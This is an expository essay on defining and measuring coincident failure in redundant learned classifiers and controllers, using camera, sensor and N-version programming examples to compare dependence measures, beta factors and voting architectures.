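# Defining Coincident Failure for Redundant Classifiers and Learned Controllers

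## Redundant channels and the figures that describe shared failure

Redundancy means giving one task to two or more components so that the system can still respond correctly when one fails. Aircraft, railway signalling and offshore oil platforms have relied on it for decades. Engineers now also apply it to learned components, which are classifiers and controllers trained on examples. How much it helps depends on how often the components fail on the same occasion. A second component gives complete protection if it works every time the first one fails, and no protection if it fails every time the first one does.

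In automated driving, this dependence also affects how much testing is needed. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) allows a lower validation target for each redundant component if an analysis verifies that the components are independent or the statistical model accounts for their dependence. Full independence may not be achievable, because different sensor principles can often reduce, but not entirely eliminate, the common factors behind poor performance (*Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, 2025).

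### Two cameras and a traffic light

Suppose a car has two forward cameras, each feeding its own neural network, which reports the colour of the traffic light ahead. Each camera with its network is a channel, one of several components that receive the same task and produce their own output for it. Each encounter with a traffic light is a demand, an occasion on which the system must respond correctly. What counts as one demand varies with the application. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studied redundant language-model agents that read chemical hazard pages, and counted each substance as one demand.

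The adjudicator is the part of the car's software that turns the two reports into one decision. It might brake whenever either camera reports red, which is a one-out-of-two (1oo2) design. With a third camera, it might follow the majority (2oo3). To score the channels, a tester also needs a reference answer, which here is the light's actual colour. That might come from the signal's log or from a person who labelled the recording. For now, a channel fails on a demand when its output differs from the reference answer.

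Suppose that the car meets 10,000 lights. Camera A misreads 1,000 of them, camera B misreads 500, and on 200 both are wrong. Every demand then falls into one of four cells:

| | Camera B wrong | Camera B right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Camera A wrong** | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| **Camera A right** | 300 | 8,700 | 9,000 |
| **Total** | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The top left cell holds the joint failures. In this example, these are simultaneous errors, meaning demands on which both channels are wrong, whether or not they report the same wrong colour.

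### Joint probability, ratio, correlation and shared fraction

Dividing the counts by 10,000 gives the error rates P(A) = 10% and P(B) = 5% and the joint failure probability P(AB) = 2%. If the errors were statistically independent, so that a mistake by one camera made a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely, the joint probability would be the product of the two rates:

P(A) × P(B) = 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%

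If two cameras misread 10% and 5% of lights and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.5% of lights, or 50 in 10,000. Without independence, the joint error rate P(AB) could be higher or lower. It can't exceed 5%, because the cameras can't both be wrong more often than the better one is. It can fall to zero as long as the two error rates add up to less than 100%. The individual error rates alone therefore place P(AB) only somewhere between 0 and 5%, and the value under independence is near the bottom of that range.

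The dependence ratio compares the observed joint probability with the independent one:

D = P(AB) / (P(A) × P(B))

Here D = 2% / 0.5% = 4, so the cameras fail together four times as often as independence predicts. In *Review of Software Design Diversity*, Bishop reports this ratio for pairs of faults in diverse programs for nuclear reactor protection, with values ranging from far above 1 to far below it. The low values occurred because some faults could only turn a correct 0 into a 1 and their counterparts in the other program could only do the reverse, so the two never caused a failure on the same input.

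The error correlation treats each channel's result as a variable that equals 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and takes the ordinary correlation between the two:

ρ = (P(AB) − P(A)P(B)) / √(P(A)(1 − P(A)) × P(B)(1 − P(B)))

For the two cameras, ρ = 0.015 / 0.0654, or about 0.23. The shared fraction is the number of joint failures divided by the average number of failures per channel. Here it is 200 / 750, or 27%, but joint failures make up 20% of camera A's failures and 40% of camera B's.

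With the same two error rates, the figures move as follows when only the number of joint failures changes:

| Joint failures in 10,000 | Joint probability | Dependence ratio | Error correlation | Shared fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (minimum) | 0% | 0 | −0.08 | 0% |
| 50 (independence) | 0.5% | 1 | 0 | 7% |
| 200 (the example) | 2% | 4 | 0.23 | 27% |
| 500 (maximum) | 5% | 10 | 0.69 | 67% |

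In the last row, camera B never errs alone, but the correlation is only 0.69 and the shared fraction only 67%. These figures can reach 1 and 100% only if the two channels have equal error rates. The dependence ratio is also limited, to 1 divided by the larger error rate. A ratio of 10 is therefore the worst possible result for these cameras, while two channels that each fail once in a thousand demands could have a ratio as high as 1,000. Comparing two pairs of channels therefore requires their error rates as well as the dependence figure.

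### The beta factor

Functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with automatic protection such as shutdown valves and gas detectors, has its own number for shared failure. K. N. Fleming introduced the beta factor in 1975, and *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) still describes it as the default model of common cause failure in standards such as IEC 61508. The model splits a channel's failure rate λ into an independent part and a part due to causes that also disable the other channel. Beta is the second part as a share of the whole:

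β = λ(common) / λ

Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides, show what this does to a 1oo2 pair. Let λ be the rate of dangerous failures that stay hidden until the next test, and τ the time between tests. The average probability that the pair fails on a demand is then roughly

((1 − β)λτ)² / 3 + βλτ / 2

The first term covers channels that happen to fail separately, and the second covers common causes. If λτ = 0.02, a single channel fails on about 1% of demands. With β = 5%, separate failures make the redundant system fail on 0.012% of demands, and common causes make it fail on 0.05%. Common causes therefore account for about four fifths of the remaining risk, although they cause only one in twenty channel failures.

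The value of beta therefore matters a great deal, and it often comes from a checklist. The IEC 61508 checklist has 37 questions and, as Rausand and Lundteigen report, yields 0.5% to 5% for logic units and 1% to 10% for sensors and valves. Field data suggest higher values. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations and proposed values of 11% to 20%, compared with 5% to 7% in an earlier handbook. For shutdown valves, they raised beta from 5% to 12%, which roughly doubles the pair's failure probability in the example above, from 0.06% to 0.13%.

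The shared fraction resembles a beta factor, but it also counts failures that coincide by chance, which is one obstacle to putting the camera table's 27% into the formula. In the table above, independent cameras already have a shared fraction of 7% with no common cause. Tunctürk and colleagues model redundant agents as having a common failure that strikes all of them at once, plus separate failures that coincide only by chance. Fitting the same split to the two cameras gives a rough correction, attributing about 172 of the 200 joint failures to the common part and 28 to chance. Tunctürk and colleagues did not measure the common part but assumed a value for it and varied that value from 0 to 1.

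Even the 172 are only a statistical excess. Hauge and colleagues counted a common cause failure only when similar components failed from the same root cause within a specified time, and a test log of right and wrong answers records no root causes. They also counted only dangerous failures that had not been detected automatically. A camera that reads green as red makes the car stop unnecessarily, which the table counts as an error but is hardly dangerous. According to a summary by IEC (2010), the publisher of IEC 61508, the standard's annex on quantifying common cause failures concerns hardware. A network that misreads a traffic light while running on a working computer has no hardware fault. Rausand and Lundteigen note that after almost five decades of analysis, the field has no generally accepted definition of a common cause failure.

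### Program versions that fail together

Software engineers met the same problem when they began to use N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification and a voter compares the results. The early case for the method assumed that the versions would fail independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests before it was run on one million random cases. A twenty-eighth, heavily tested program supplied the reference answers. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of cases. But at least two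 versions failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. On two cases, eight versions failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

In one pair from their data, version 8 failed 323 times and version 20 failed 936 times, and version 20 failed on every case that version 8 got wrong. If the pair needed just one correct version, adding version 20 to version 8 would have prevented no failures. The dependence ratio is about 1,070, the highest that these error rates permit, but the error correlation is only 0.59 and the shared fraction is 51%.

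The task may partly explain the size of the effect. Bishop points out that the launch program combines many conditions with OR, which hides a mistake in one condition whenever another is already true. Mistakes in two versions then tend to surface on the same inputs, even if the mistakes are unrelated. Bishop thinks the launch program could be "something of a 'worst case'" in this respect.

Recent studies of AI-written programs found similar results, with smaller numbers. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 versions written by AI coding agents and found 429 joint failures, where 115 were expected. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence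 in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve language models solve 224 programming problems. Majority voting among three programs achieved 43% of the reliability gain that would have been possible if failures were independent.

All these counts depend on the definition of failure. Each test case in the 1986 experiment produced 241 true-or-false results, but only the last, the launch decision, was a real output. Knight and Leveson recorded a failure if any of the 241 was wrong or if the program crashed. Two versions could therefore count as failing together even if their errors were in different intermediate results. Knight and Leveson defended this broad definition in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, arguing that what matters is "whether failures are coincident", not whether the underlying faults are identical.

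Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005), in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, define a coincident failure as two or more versions responding incorrectly on the same test case, whether their results are similar or different. They ran 34 versions of an aircraft sensor program on 100,000 cases, and only two pairs failed together. Versions 22 and 34 did so 25 times, against about 8 expected by chance. Versions 29 and 34 did so 32 times, but they failed so often individually that about 37 shared failures would be expected by chance.

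The comparison changes again when expected joint failures are calculated separately for each of Cai and colleagues' categories of test cases, which are based on how many aircraft sensors had failed and when. Versions 22 and 34 both failed mostly when a sensor broke down during the run. If they failed independently within each category, we would expect between 23 and 24 joint failures, very close to the 25 observed. Version 29's failures all fall in a single category of exceptional cases. If versions 29 and 34 failed independently within that category, we would expect 18 joint failures, well below the 32 observed. On the same test results, versions 22 and 34 now look independent and versions 29 and 34 dependent, the reverse of the earlier comparison.

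### Neural networks with separate training

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) provided early evidence that separately trained networks make correlated errors. The researchers trained pairs of small image classifiers on handwritten letters and on photographs of ten kinds of object, and varied whether the two networks shared their training data, their architecture and the method that set their starting weights. With shared training data, the error correlation was 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for photographs. When the networks shared none of the three, it was 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs. Nearly all of the reduction came from separating the data.

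For two channels with the same small error rate p, Gottschalk and colleagues derive a handy approximation:

P(AB) ≈ ρp + p²

The second term is the joint failure rate under independence. If p is one in a thousand, even a correlation of 0.01 makes the first term ten times as large as the second. The letter networks erred on about 10% of images. If the two error rates are equal, a correlation of 0.58 gives a joint rate of about 6.5%, six times the rate under independence. The photograph networks had a higher correlation but erred on a third of all images, so their dependence ratio is lower, about 2.3, and the two measures rank the pairs differently.

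Giving networks different inputs lowered the correlation more than using different networks did. When five networks each saw a three-dimensional digit from its own angle, the average correlation was about 0.24. Training two networks on the same images to avoid each other's mistakes could push the correlation below 0.3, but only at extreme settings, where average accuracy dropped from 91% to about 72%. These were simple networks on small academic datasets, so the numbers should not be applied to a modern driving system. The results do show that training networks separately is not evidence that they fail independently, so independence has to be measured. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving a sufficiently low correlation takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

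They used the simplest available definition of failure, in which a network fails when its label differs from the true one and a pair fails when both networks do. For the traffic light, the "both failed" cell would then include a red light that both cameras read as green, a red light that camera A reads as green and camera B as amber, and a green light that both read as red. An adjudicator and the traffic at the junction may respond quite differently to these cases. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) separates the chance that two models are both wrong from the chance that, when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer. The formulas above can be computed for any of these events, so anyone using them has to choose which one counts as "both failed".

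## Which combination of errors defeats each architecture

Whether two wrong cameras endanger the car depends on what the adjudicator does with their reports. For simplicity, assume that only a report of red calls for braking. A camera then misses the demand for braking if it reports any other colour at a red light, and makes a false call if it reports red at a green light. The whole system can likewise miss a required safety action or take an unnecessary one.

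### Two channels and one action

In a 1oo2 design, the car brakes if either camera reports red, so it runs a red light only if both cameras fail to report red. Their wrong labels don't have to match, so one green and one amber defeat the design just as two greens do. At a green light, however, a single false report of red stops the car.

A 2oo2 design brakes only if both cameras report red. It fails to brake at a red light if either camera misses it, and it brakes needlessly only if both cameras falsely report red at the same light.

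In probabilities, 1oo2 misses with P(AB) and 2oo2 with P(A) + P(B) − P(AB). The last term is there because the sum of the two rates counts twice the lights that both cameras miss. Suppose that each camera misses 1% of red lights and both miss 0.2%, and that false calls at other lights have the same rates and the same overlap:

| Design | Missed braking at red lights | Unneeded braking at other lights |
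|---|---|---|
| One camera | 1% | 1% |
| 1oo2 | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 2oo2 | 1.8% | 0.2% |

The 1oo2 design cuts missed braking to a fifth of a single camera's rate, but it nearly doubles unneeded braking. The 2oo2 design reduces unneeded braking but increases missed braking.

*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) illustrates the trade-off between missed and needless shutdowns with two shutdown valves on one pipeline. Either valve can stop the flow, so an emergency shutdown fails only if both stay open. But either valve can interrupt production by closing when there is no emergency. In general, if M of N channels must call for the action, the system misses when N − M + 1 channels miss, and it acts needlessly when M channels make false calls.

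Lundteigen and Rausand express the same rule in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* as the number of faulty channels a design tolerates. A 1oo3 design tolerates two misses and no false calls, 2oo3 tolerates one of each, and 2oo4 tolerates two misses and one false call. The two numbers add up to N − 1, so a designer with a fixed number of channels can only move protection from one kind of failure to the other.

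IEC 61508 classes an unneeded action as a safe failure, which is reasonable for most shutdown valves but less so for a car that brakes hard in front of a lorry. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of an airbag that inflates while someone is driving. Unneeded actions can also cause danger indirectly. Ye warns that operators lose trust in a system that often trips for no reason, and may switch it off.

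Dependence between the channels also affects the two designs in opposite ways. If the two cameras' misses were independent, 1oo2 would miss 0.01% of red lights and 2oo2 would miss 1.99%. If the cameras always missed the same lights, both designs would miss 1%. More overlap in misses therefore makes 1oo2 worse at catching red lights and 2oo2 better. More overlap in false alarms reduces unneeded braking in 1oo2 and increases it in 2oo2. The 0.2% overlap, a dependence ratio of 20, is therefore harmful or mildly helpful depending on the design and the direction of the error.

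A tester therefore needs separate overlap figures for misses and for false calls. The 200 joint failures in the earlier camera table include lights of all colours, so they can't be used to calculate how often a 1oo2 car would run a red light. One figure can't replace the other, because misses and false calls may have different causes. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that a stuck actuator can stop a valve from closing on command but can't make it close too early. They doubt that the IEC 61508 checklist for the beta factor suits false trips, and Ye notes that the beta for false trips may differ from the one for dangerous failures.

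The choice of beta matters a great deal for designs that need two calls. For a 2oo3 design, Ye gives the rate of unneeded trips as

6(1 − β)²λ²T + βλ

where λ is the rate of false trips per channel and T the time it takes to repair a channel. Suppose that each channel trips falsely once in 100,000 hours, that a repair takes 24 hours and that beta is 10%. The system then trips needlessly about once in a million hours, and common causes account for roughly 99% of those trips. A 1oo2 pair of the same channels would trip about twenty times as often, by Ye's simple formula of 2λ. A textbook formula that Lundteigen and Rausand list has (2 − β)λ for these trips, because a cause that trips both channels produces only one shutdown.

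### Comparators and votes over labels

A comparator passes on a colour only if both cameras report the same one, and otherwise triggers a fallback, which in this example is braking. At a red light, it passes on a wrong colour only if both cameras report the same wrong colour. If camera A reports green and camera B reports amber, the 1oo2 car drives through the light, while the car with the comparator brakes because the reports differ.

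This advantage exists only if there are at least three possible outputs. If each camera can report only "red" or "not red", two wrong reports always match, and a comparator that brakes on disagreement behaves like 1oo2. With more labels, the comparator misses a subset of the red lights that 1oo2 misses, and the size of that subset depends on the probability that two wrong labels match. However, the comparator also brakes at a green light when one camera reports green and the other amber, whereas 1oo2 lets the car drive on.

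Published definitions often leave out this part of the design. The Laboratory for System Dependability's *N-version Machine Learning System*, a research page from the University of Tsukuba, uses almost the same example of a car with two cameras and two classifiers that must recognise a traffic signal. It describes three arrangements, with two models on one image, one model on two images, or two models on two images. In each, as in the study by Gottschalk and colleagues, the system is wrong when both outputs are wrong. This is exactly when a 1oo2 design misses. The definition is too broad for a comparator, since it includes wrong labels that don't match. It also doesn't fit a system that must pick one of two conflicting labels, which can pick the wrong one when only one channel has erred.

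The same outputs from three channels can defeat one adjudicator but not another. Suppose the light is red and the cameras report green, amber and red. If the adjudicator first converts each report into a yes-or-no vote on braking, green and amber both count as votes against, and the car runs the light. If it votes on the colours themselves, no colour has a majority, and the car stops if its fallback is to brake.

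The following table lists the events that defeat each design, assuming that the comparator and the vote over labels trigger the safety action whenever there is no agreement.

| Design | Missed safety action | Unneeded safety action |
|---|---|---|
| 1oo2 | Both channels miss, whatever labels they give | At least one channel makes a false call |
| 2oo2 | At least one channel misses | Both channels make a false call |
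| Comparator over labels, two channels | Both channels are wrong and give the same wrong label | At least one channel is wrong, unless both give the same wrong label and that label does not call for the action |
| 2oo3 on a yes-or-no decision | At least two channels miss | At least two channels make a false call |
| Majority vote over labels, three channels | At least two channels give the same wrong label | At least two channels are wrong, unless two of them share a wrong label that does not call for the action |

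Experiments with object detectors show how much the result depends on the rule for combining outputs alone. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) ran several detectors on 2,000 images from a driving simulator and combined their results in three ways. The affirmative rule keeps every object that any detector reports, the consensus rule keeps objects that at least half of them report, and the unanimous rule keeps only objects that all of them report. With three detectors, these rules correspond to 1oo3, 2oo3 and 3oo3.

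Nagao and Machida also calculated limits that hold for any voting rule. With three different detectors, all three were right on 70.0% of objects and at least one was right on 93.2%, averaged over the images. No voting rule can correct the remaining 6.8%, where all three are wrong. For the 23% where only one or two detectors are right, the outcome depends on the rule. The 93.2% upper limit is optimistic, because a voter has no way to tell which detector is right, and a rule that keeps every report to avoid missing objects also keeps every false one.

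On a standard accuracy score that runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false objects, the three detectors reached 0.584 with the affirmative rule, 0.560 with consensus and 0.481 with unanimity. The best single detector of the three scored 0.588. With four detectors, consensus did best, at 0.609. But consensus requires agreement from at least half the detectors, which is two out of four, so this is a 2oo4 design and does not need a majority.

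### Three channels and their triple overlap

A 2oo3 vote on a yes-or-no decision fails when at least two channels fail. To calculate the probability, start with the three pairs and add up P(12) + P(13) + P(23). A demand on which exactly two channels fail belongs to one pair, so the sum counts it once, as it should. A demand on which all three fail belongs to every pair, so the sum counts it three times. Subtracting two of those three counts gives

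P(vote fails) = P(12) + P(13) + P(23) − 2P(123)

The formula holds for any kind of dependence. Its difficulty is the last term, which the pair probabilities don't determine. Suppose that each channel fails on 0.01 of demands and each pair on 0.002. The three channels could fail together never, or on every demand on which any two of them fail. In 10,000 demands, the possibilities look like this:

| All three fail | Exactly two fail | The 2oo3 vote fails | A 1oo3 design fails |
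|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 10 | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The vote's failure probability can be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.006, even though each channel's error rate, each pair's dependence ratio (20) and each pair's error correlation (about 0.19) are the same in every row. Measurements of the pairs alone therefore cannot distinguish the rows. The vote does best when the overlaps fall on the same 20 demands, because it then fails only on those 20. That is the worst case for 1oo3, which needs just one working channel but has none on those demands.

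Dependence models often fix the triple overlap by assumption. The plain beta factor model assumes that a common cause disables every channel, so in the example the vote fails on close to 0.002 of demands. According to SINTEF's *Use of the PDS method for railway applications*, the PDS method, a Norwegian approach to reliability calculation, instead multiplies the beta factor by a correction factor that depends on the voting design, and a draft revision of IEC 61508 suggested similar corrections. In the PDS formula that Lundteigen and Rausand reproduce, the factor for 2oo3 is 2.0. In the example, this means that the third channel fails in half of the cases in which the other two fail, and that the vote fails on 0.004 of demands.

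*Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, by Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, uses a third assumption for redundant perception networks. Its general formula assumes that when channel 1 fails, channels 2 and 3 fail independently of each other. In the example, each of them fails on a fifth of channel 1's failures, so all three would fail on 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0004 of demands, and the vote would fail on 0.0052. That is 2.6 times the failure rate the beta factor gives from the same pair data.

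A 2oo3 vote fails at least as often as the two members that fail together most often, because any two simultaneous failures defeat it. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from their 48 AI-written program versions and counted a group as failed whenever at least two members failed on the same input, whether or not their outputs matched. Of these groups, 11,844 never failed. The results for the rest fit a pattern in which 18 versions all fail on the same 419 inputs and two other versions both fail on the same 10.

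A group with two or three of those 18 versions fails on all 419 inputs, whether the remaining member is perfect or has the same fault. These 5,406 groups account for nearly all of the average of 131 failures per group. Voting did reduce the worst case, from 10,469 failures for a single version to 419 for a group. Ron and colleagues found that the most common shared mistake was to compute the circle through three points where the specification required the smallest circle that encloses them.

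Their count is cautious for a voter that compares complete outputs, because two faulty versions could have errors in different places among the 241 true-or-false results. The voter would then find no majority, and the system would lose service but not give a wrong answer.

### BMW's pedestrian example

K-out-of-n models calculate a system's failure probability from those of its channels. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* mentions them as an option for perception systems with majority voting, and BMW's *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* uses one to show how redundancy can reduce the amount of test data needed. In BMW's example, a car has three sensors (camera, lidar, which is a laser scanner, and radar) and brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of them detect the person. In an illustrative sample of 1,000 encounters, sensor 1 never misses,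 sensor 2 misses once and sensor 3 misses twice.

Zero misses in 1,000 encounters doesn't show that a sensor never misses. The BMW calculation therefore adds one to the number of misses and two to the number of encounters, which is the average estimate if every failure probability was equally plausible before the test. This gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, or roughly 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%. If the sensors miss independently, each pair probability is the product of two of these, and the triple probability is the product of all three:

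p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

The vote would fail in 1.1 of every 100,000 encounters. To reach the same estimate by testing the complete car, BMW would need about 100,000 consecutive successful stops. The calculation needs only 1,000 encounters because it assumes that the errors are independent.

That assumption carries nearly all the weight. Suppose that sensors 2 and 3 share some of their misses, while sensor 1 remains independent of both:

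| Share of sensor 2's misses that sensor 3 also misses | Failed votes in 100,000 encounters | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (independence) | 1.1 | 1 |
| 1% | 2.5 | 2.3 times |
| 10% | 20 | 19 times |
| 50% | 100 | 91 times |

A 10% overlap corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.08, a third of the 0.24 that Gottschalk and colleagues found for networks with different viewing angles. Sensors that work on different physical principles may well have less correlated errors than those networks, but the correlation would have to be far lower for the figure of 1.1 to hold.

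The 1,000 encounters were too few to reliably reveal the problem. With a 10% overlap, the expected number of joint misses by sensors 2 and 3 is about 0.2, so there is an 82% chance that the log would contain none. The same data can support an estimate of 1.1 in 100,000 or 20 in 100,000, depending on what the analyst assumes.

Such an overlap does not require any interaction between the sensors, either. If all the misses of sensors 2 and 3 occurred in the same tenth of encounters, such as those at dusk in rain, each sensor's miss rate there would be ten times its overall rate. Even if the sensors missed independently within that tenth, they would miss together ten times as often overall as the product of their overall miss rates predicts, and the vote would fail in about 6.5 of 100,000 encounters.

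The BMW framework calls the calculation only a first analysis, and elsewhere it gives an example of shared misses in which radar and lidar software both have trouble telling a stationary object from the background. It proposes training the channels on separate data, estimating each sensor's performance separately for each type of hazard, and splitting the data further where a common cause can be identified. It also mentions general models of dependent failure, including the beta factor, but notes that their parameters are hard to estimate from rare failures.

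In another example, a car has stopped between two lanes and blocks part of the road. The system may fail to react in at most 5 of 10 million such encounters, and demonstrating this directly would take about 2 million successful trials. BMW's simplified design again uses a 2oo3 vote, partly so that one mistaken sensor cannot cause an emergency stop. Any two channels that both miss the stopped car defeat the vote, so no pair may do so in more than 5 of 10 million encounters.

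### What counts as a failed vote

Wen and colleagues show how much a result can depend on what the voter does when channels disagree. They study rejuvenation, which means restarting a network from a clean copy to remove faults or the effects of an attack. Because networks can drop out and return, the system may have three, two or one working at a time, and each case has its own voting rule.

With three networks, the voted output is wrong when two or more networks are wrong. With two, it is wrong only when both give similar wrong outputs. If they disagree, the voter safely skips the decision. With one, the voter accepts whatever that network reports, including its errors. If one network reads a stop sign as a speed limit of 30 and another reads it as a limit of 50, this counts as a failure while the third network is working, even if the third network is right. If the third network is offline,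 the same two errors count as a safe skip.

Wen and colleagues trained three networks to classify photographs of German road signs, which the networks misclassified 6.3% of the time on average. To measure dependence, they took each pair of networks and divided the number of signs both got wrong by the larger of the two error counts. The average across pairs was 0.44. This measure ignores whether the wrong labels match, so it suits the rule for three networks but overstates failures of the pair, which fails only when both networks give similar wrong outputs.

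Both networks are wrong on about 0.44 × 6.3% = 2.8% of signs, so the pair's reliability is still 97.2%, compared with 93.7% for a single network. Exactly one network is wrong on a further 7.0% of signs, and the voter skips those. The pair therefore names the sign correctly only about 90% of the time, less often than one network alone. Whether the pair is the better system depends on the consequences of skipping a decision.

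For three networks, the dependence formula that Wen and colleagues cite gives a reliability of 94.1%. They published 98.9% because a misplaced bracket in the version they applied multiplies part of the formula by the error rate a second time. The same mistake gives three networks with deliberately injected faults a higher published reliability (92.7%) than two healthy networks and one faulty one (88.2%).

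The mistake also affects the main comparison. Over a simulated sequence of attacks, failures and restarts, Wen and colleagues report a reliability of 96.7% for two networks and 95.3% for three. They say the two-network system does better because it can skip when the networks disagree. Correcting the bracket would lower the figure for three networks and widen the two-network system's lead.

In Wen and colleagues' driving simulations, a skipped decision was no longer harmless. Three detectors watched for other vehicles, and the voter produced an output only if at least two agreed. Otherwise, the car kept its speed and steering unchanged. If the car was approaching a stationary vehicle, this was a missed braking action, and one faulty detector and one silent one could be enough to cause it. They judged these runs by collisions, and the car crashed in 33 of 40 runs without scheduled restarts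 and in none of 40 with them. The comparator's advantage in missed actions therefore depends on the car doing something safe when it receives no output.

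## Labels: both wrong, or both wrong in the same way

Suppose that in 120 of the two cameras' 200 joint failures both cameras report the same wrong colour, and that in the other 80 they report different wrong colours. The joint failure probability of 2% then has two parts:

P(both wrong) = P(both wrong, same label) + P(both wrong, different labels)

2% = 1.2% + 0.8%

The matching rate is the fraction of simultaneous errors in which the wrong outputs are identical, here 60%. Multiplying the number of simultaneous errors by this rate gives the number that a comparator misses.

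In *A Practical Implementation of Maximum Likelihood Voting*, Kim, Vouk and McAllister make the same distinction for redundant programs. Among coincident failures, they single out "identical-and-wrong" answers as unsafe, because the voter "has no way of telling that a failure has occurred".

Each kind of joint failure needs its own baseline. If the cameras erred independently, both would be wrong on 0.5% of lights. If each misreading was also equally likely to be either of the two wrong colours, half of those joint errors would match, giving a baseline of 0.25% for identical wrong outputs. The observed rate of identical wrong outputs, 1.2%, is 4.8 times that baseline, while the dependence ratio for simultaneous errors is 4. Dividing 1.2% by 0.5%, the baseline for simultaneous errors, would give only 2.4 and understate the cameras' dependence.

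With two possible labels, two wrong channels always match, so the second part of the sum is zero. With r possible labels, r − 1 are wrong. If the channels pick among them independently and evenly, the matching rate is 1/(r − 1), or 50% for three labels, 11% for ten and 1% for a hundred. If some wrong labels are more popular than others, the rate is

s₁t₁ + s₂t₂ + s₃t₃ + …

where s and t are the shares of channel A's and channel B's errors that go to each wrong label.

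The share of errors that goes to each wrong label has to be measured for the individual demand, or at least for demands of the same kind. A carelessly written 4 may look like a 9 to any classifier, and a careless 1 like a 7. Errors could be spread evenly across the digits over a whole test, suggesting a matching rate of 11%, even though the classifiers' wrong answers agree on nearly every image. Finding the true rate requires comparing the wrong labels on each demand.

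### Three channels and a growing number of labels

If three channels vote on the label and each is independently wrong on 10% of demands, exactly two are wrong with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%, and all three with probability 0.1³ = 0.1%. With two labels, the majority is therefore wrong on 2.8% of demands.

With ten labels and evenly spread errors, two wrong channels agree one time in nine, so they outvote a correct third channel in 0.3% of cases. When all three channels are wrong, at least two agree with probability 1 − (8/9 × 7/9), or 31%, which adds 0.03%. A wrong label therefore wins in about 0.33% of cases. In another 2.47%, no label has a majority.

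| Possible labels | Right label wins | Wrong label wins | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.2% | 2.80% | 0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 1.45% | 1.35% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| 100 | 97.2% | 0.03% | 2.77% |

The extra labels don't make the vote right any more often. They only turn wrong outputs into missing ones.

McAllister, Sun and Vouk (1987), in *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*, propose consensus majority voting, which picks the most common output even if it has less than half the votes, and breaks ties at random. With eleven versions and three possible outputs, for example, the right output might get five votes and the two wrong ones three each. An ordinary majority vote needs six and would return no output, while consensus majority voting would pick the right one.

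When the three channels with ten labels have no majority, all three disagree, and the rule picks one of their labels at random. This raises the share of right outputs from 97.2% to 98.0%, but it multiplies the share of wrong outputs by six, from 0.33% to 2.0%. McAllister and colleagues therefore suggest breaking ties at random only where a wrong answer and no answer have the same impact. Their impacts are very different in a car that can brake when its channels disagree.

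### When agreement is evidence of being right

McAllister and colleagues say that earlier reliability models equated agreement with correctness. To separate the two, they define a correctness factor, the probability that an output is right given that i channels agree on it.

In the two-label example, a two-to-one vote is right 90% of the time, exactly as often as a single channel, because the dissenting vote cancels one of the two votes in favour. With ten labels, a two-to-one vote is right 98.7% of the time, because two wrong channels rarely pick the same label. Unanimous votes are right 99.86% of the time with two labels and 99.998% with ten.

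For n channels that are each right with probability p, the probability of any particular wrong output is q = (1 − p)/(r − 1), and the correctness factor for a majority of i channels is

c = 1 / (1 + (r − 1) × (q/p)ⁱ × ((1 − q)/(1 − p))ⁿ⁻ⁱ)

Each further channel that joins the majority multiplies the second term of the denominator by q(1 − p)/(p(1 − q)). This factor is below 1, and the evidence grows stronger, only if q is smaller than p. Substituting for q turns the condition into

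p > 1/r

Agreement among more channels is stronger evidence that an answer is right only if each channel is right more than 1/r of the time. Below that threshold, each particular wrong answer is more common than the right one, so a larger majority makes the agreed answer less likely to be right.

McAllister and colleagues tabulate the case of fifteen versions with two possible outputs. If each version is right 51% of the time, an output with eight votes is right 51% of the time and one with all fifteen votes is right 65% of the time. If each version is right 49% of the time, those figures are 49% and 35%. More votes make an output more likely to be right only if each version is right more than 50% of the time. With ten outputs and errors spread evenly among the wrong labels, that threshold drops to 10%. A version that is right only 15% of the time would give each wrong label just 9.4% of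 the time, so the right label would still be the most common one.

When the number of possible outputs is practically unlimited, two matching answers are enough to identify the right output, provided that wrong answers don't match each other. Seven versions that are each right half the time would include at least two right ones, and so identify the right output, in 93.75% of cases. With two possible outputs, a majority of the same seven versions would be right only half the time. McAllister and colleagues warn that accepting any matching pair "can lead to disaster" if wrong answers can match.

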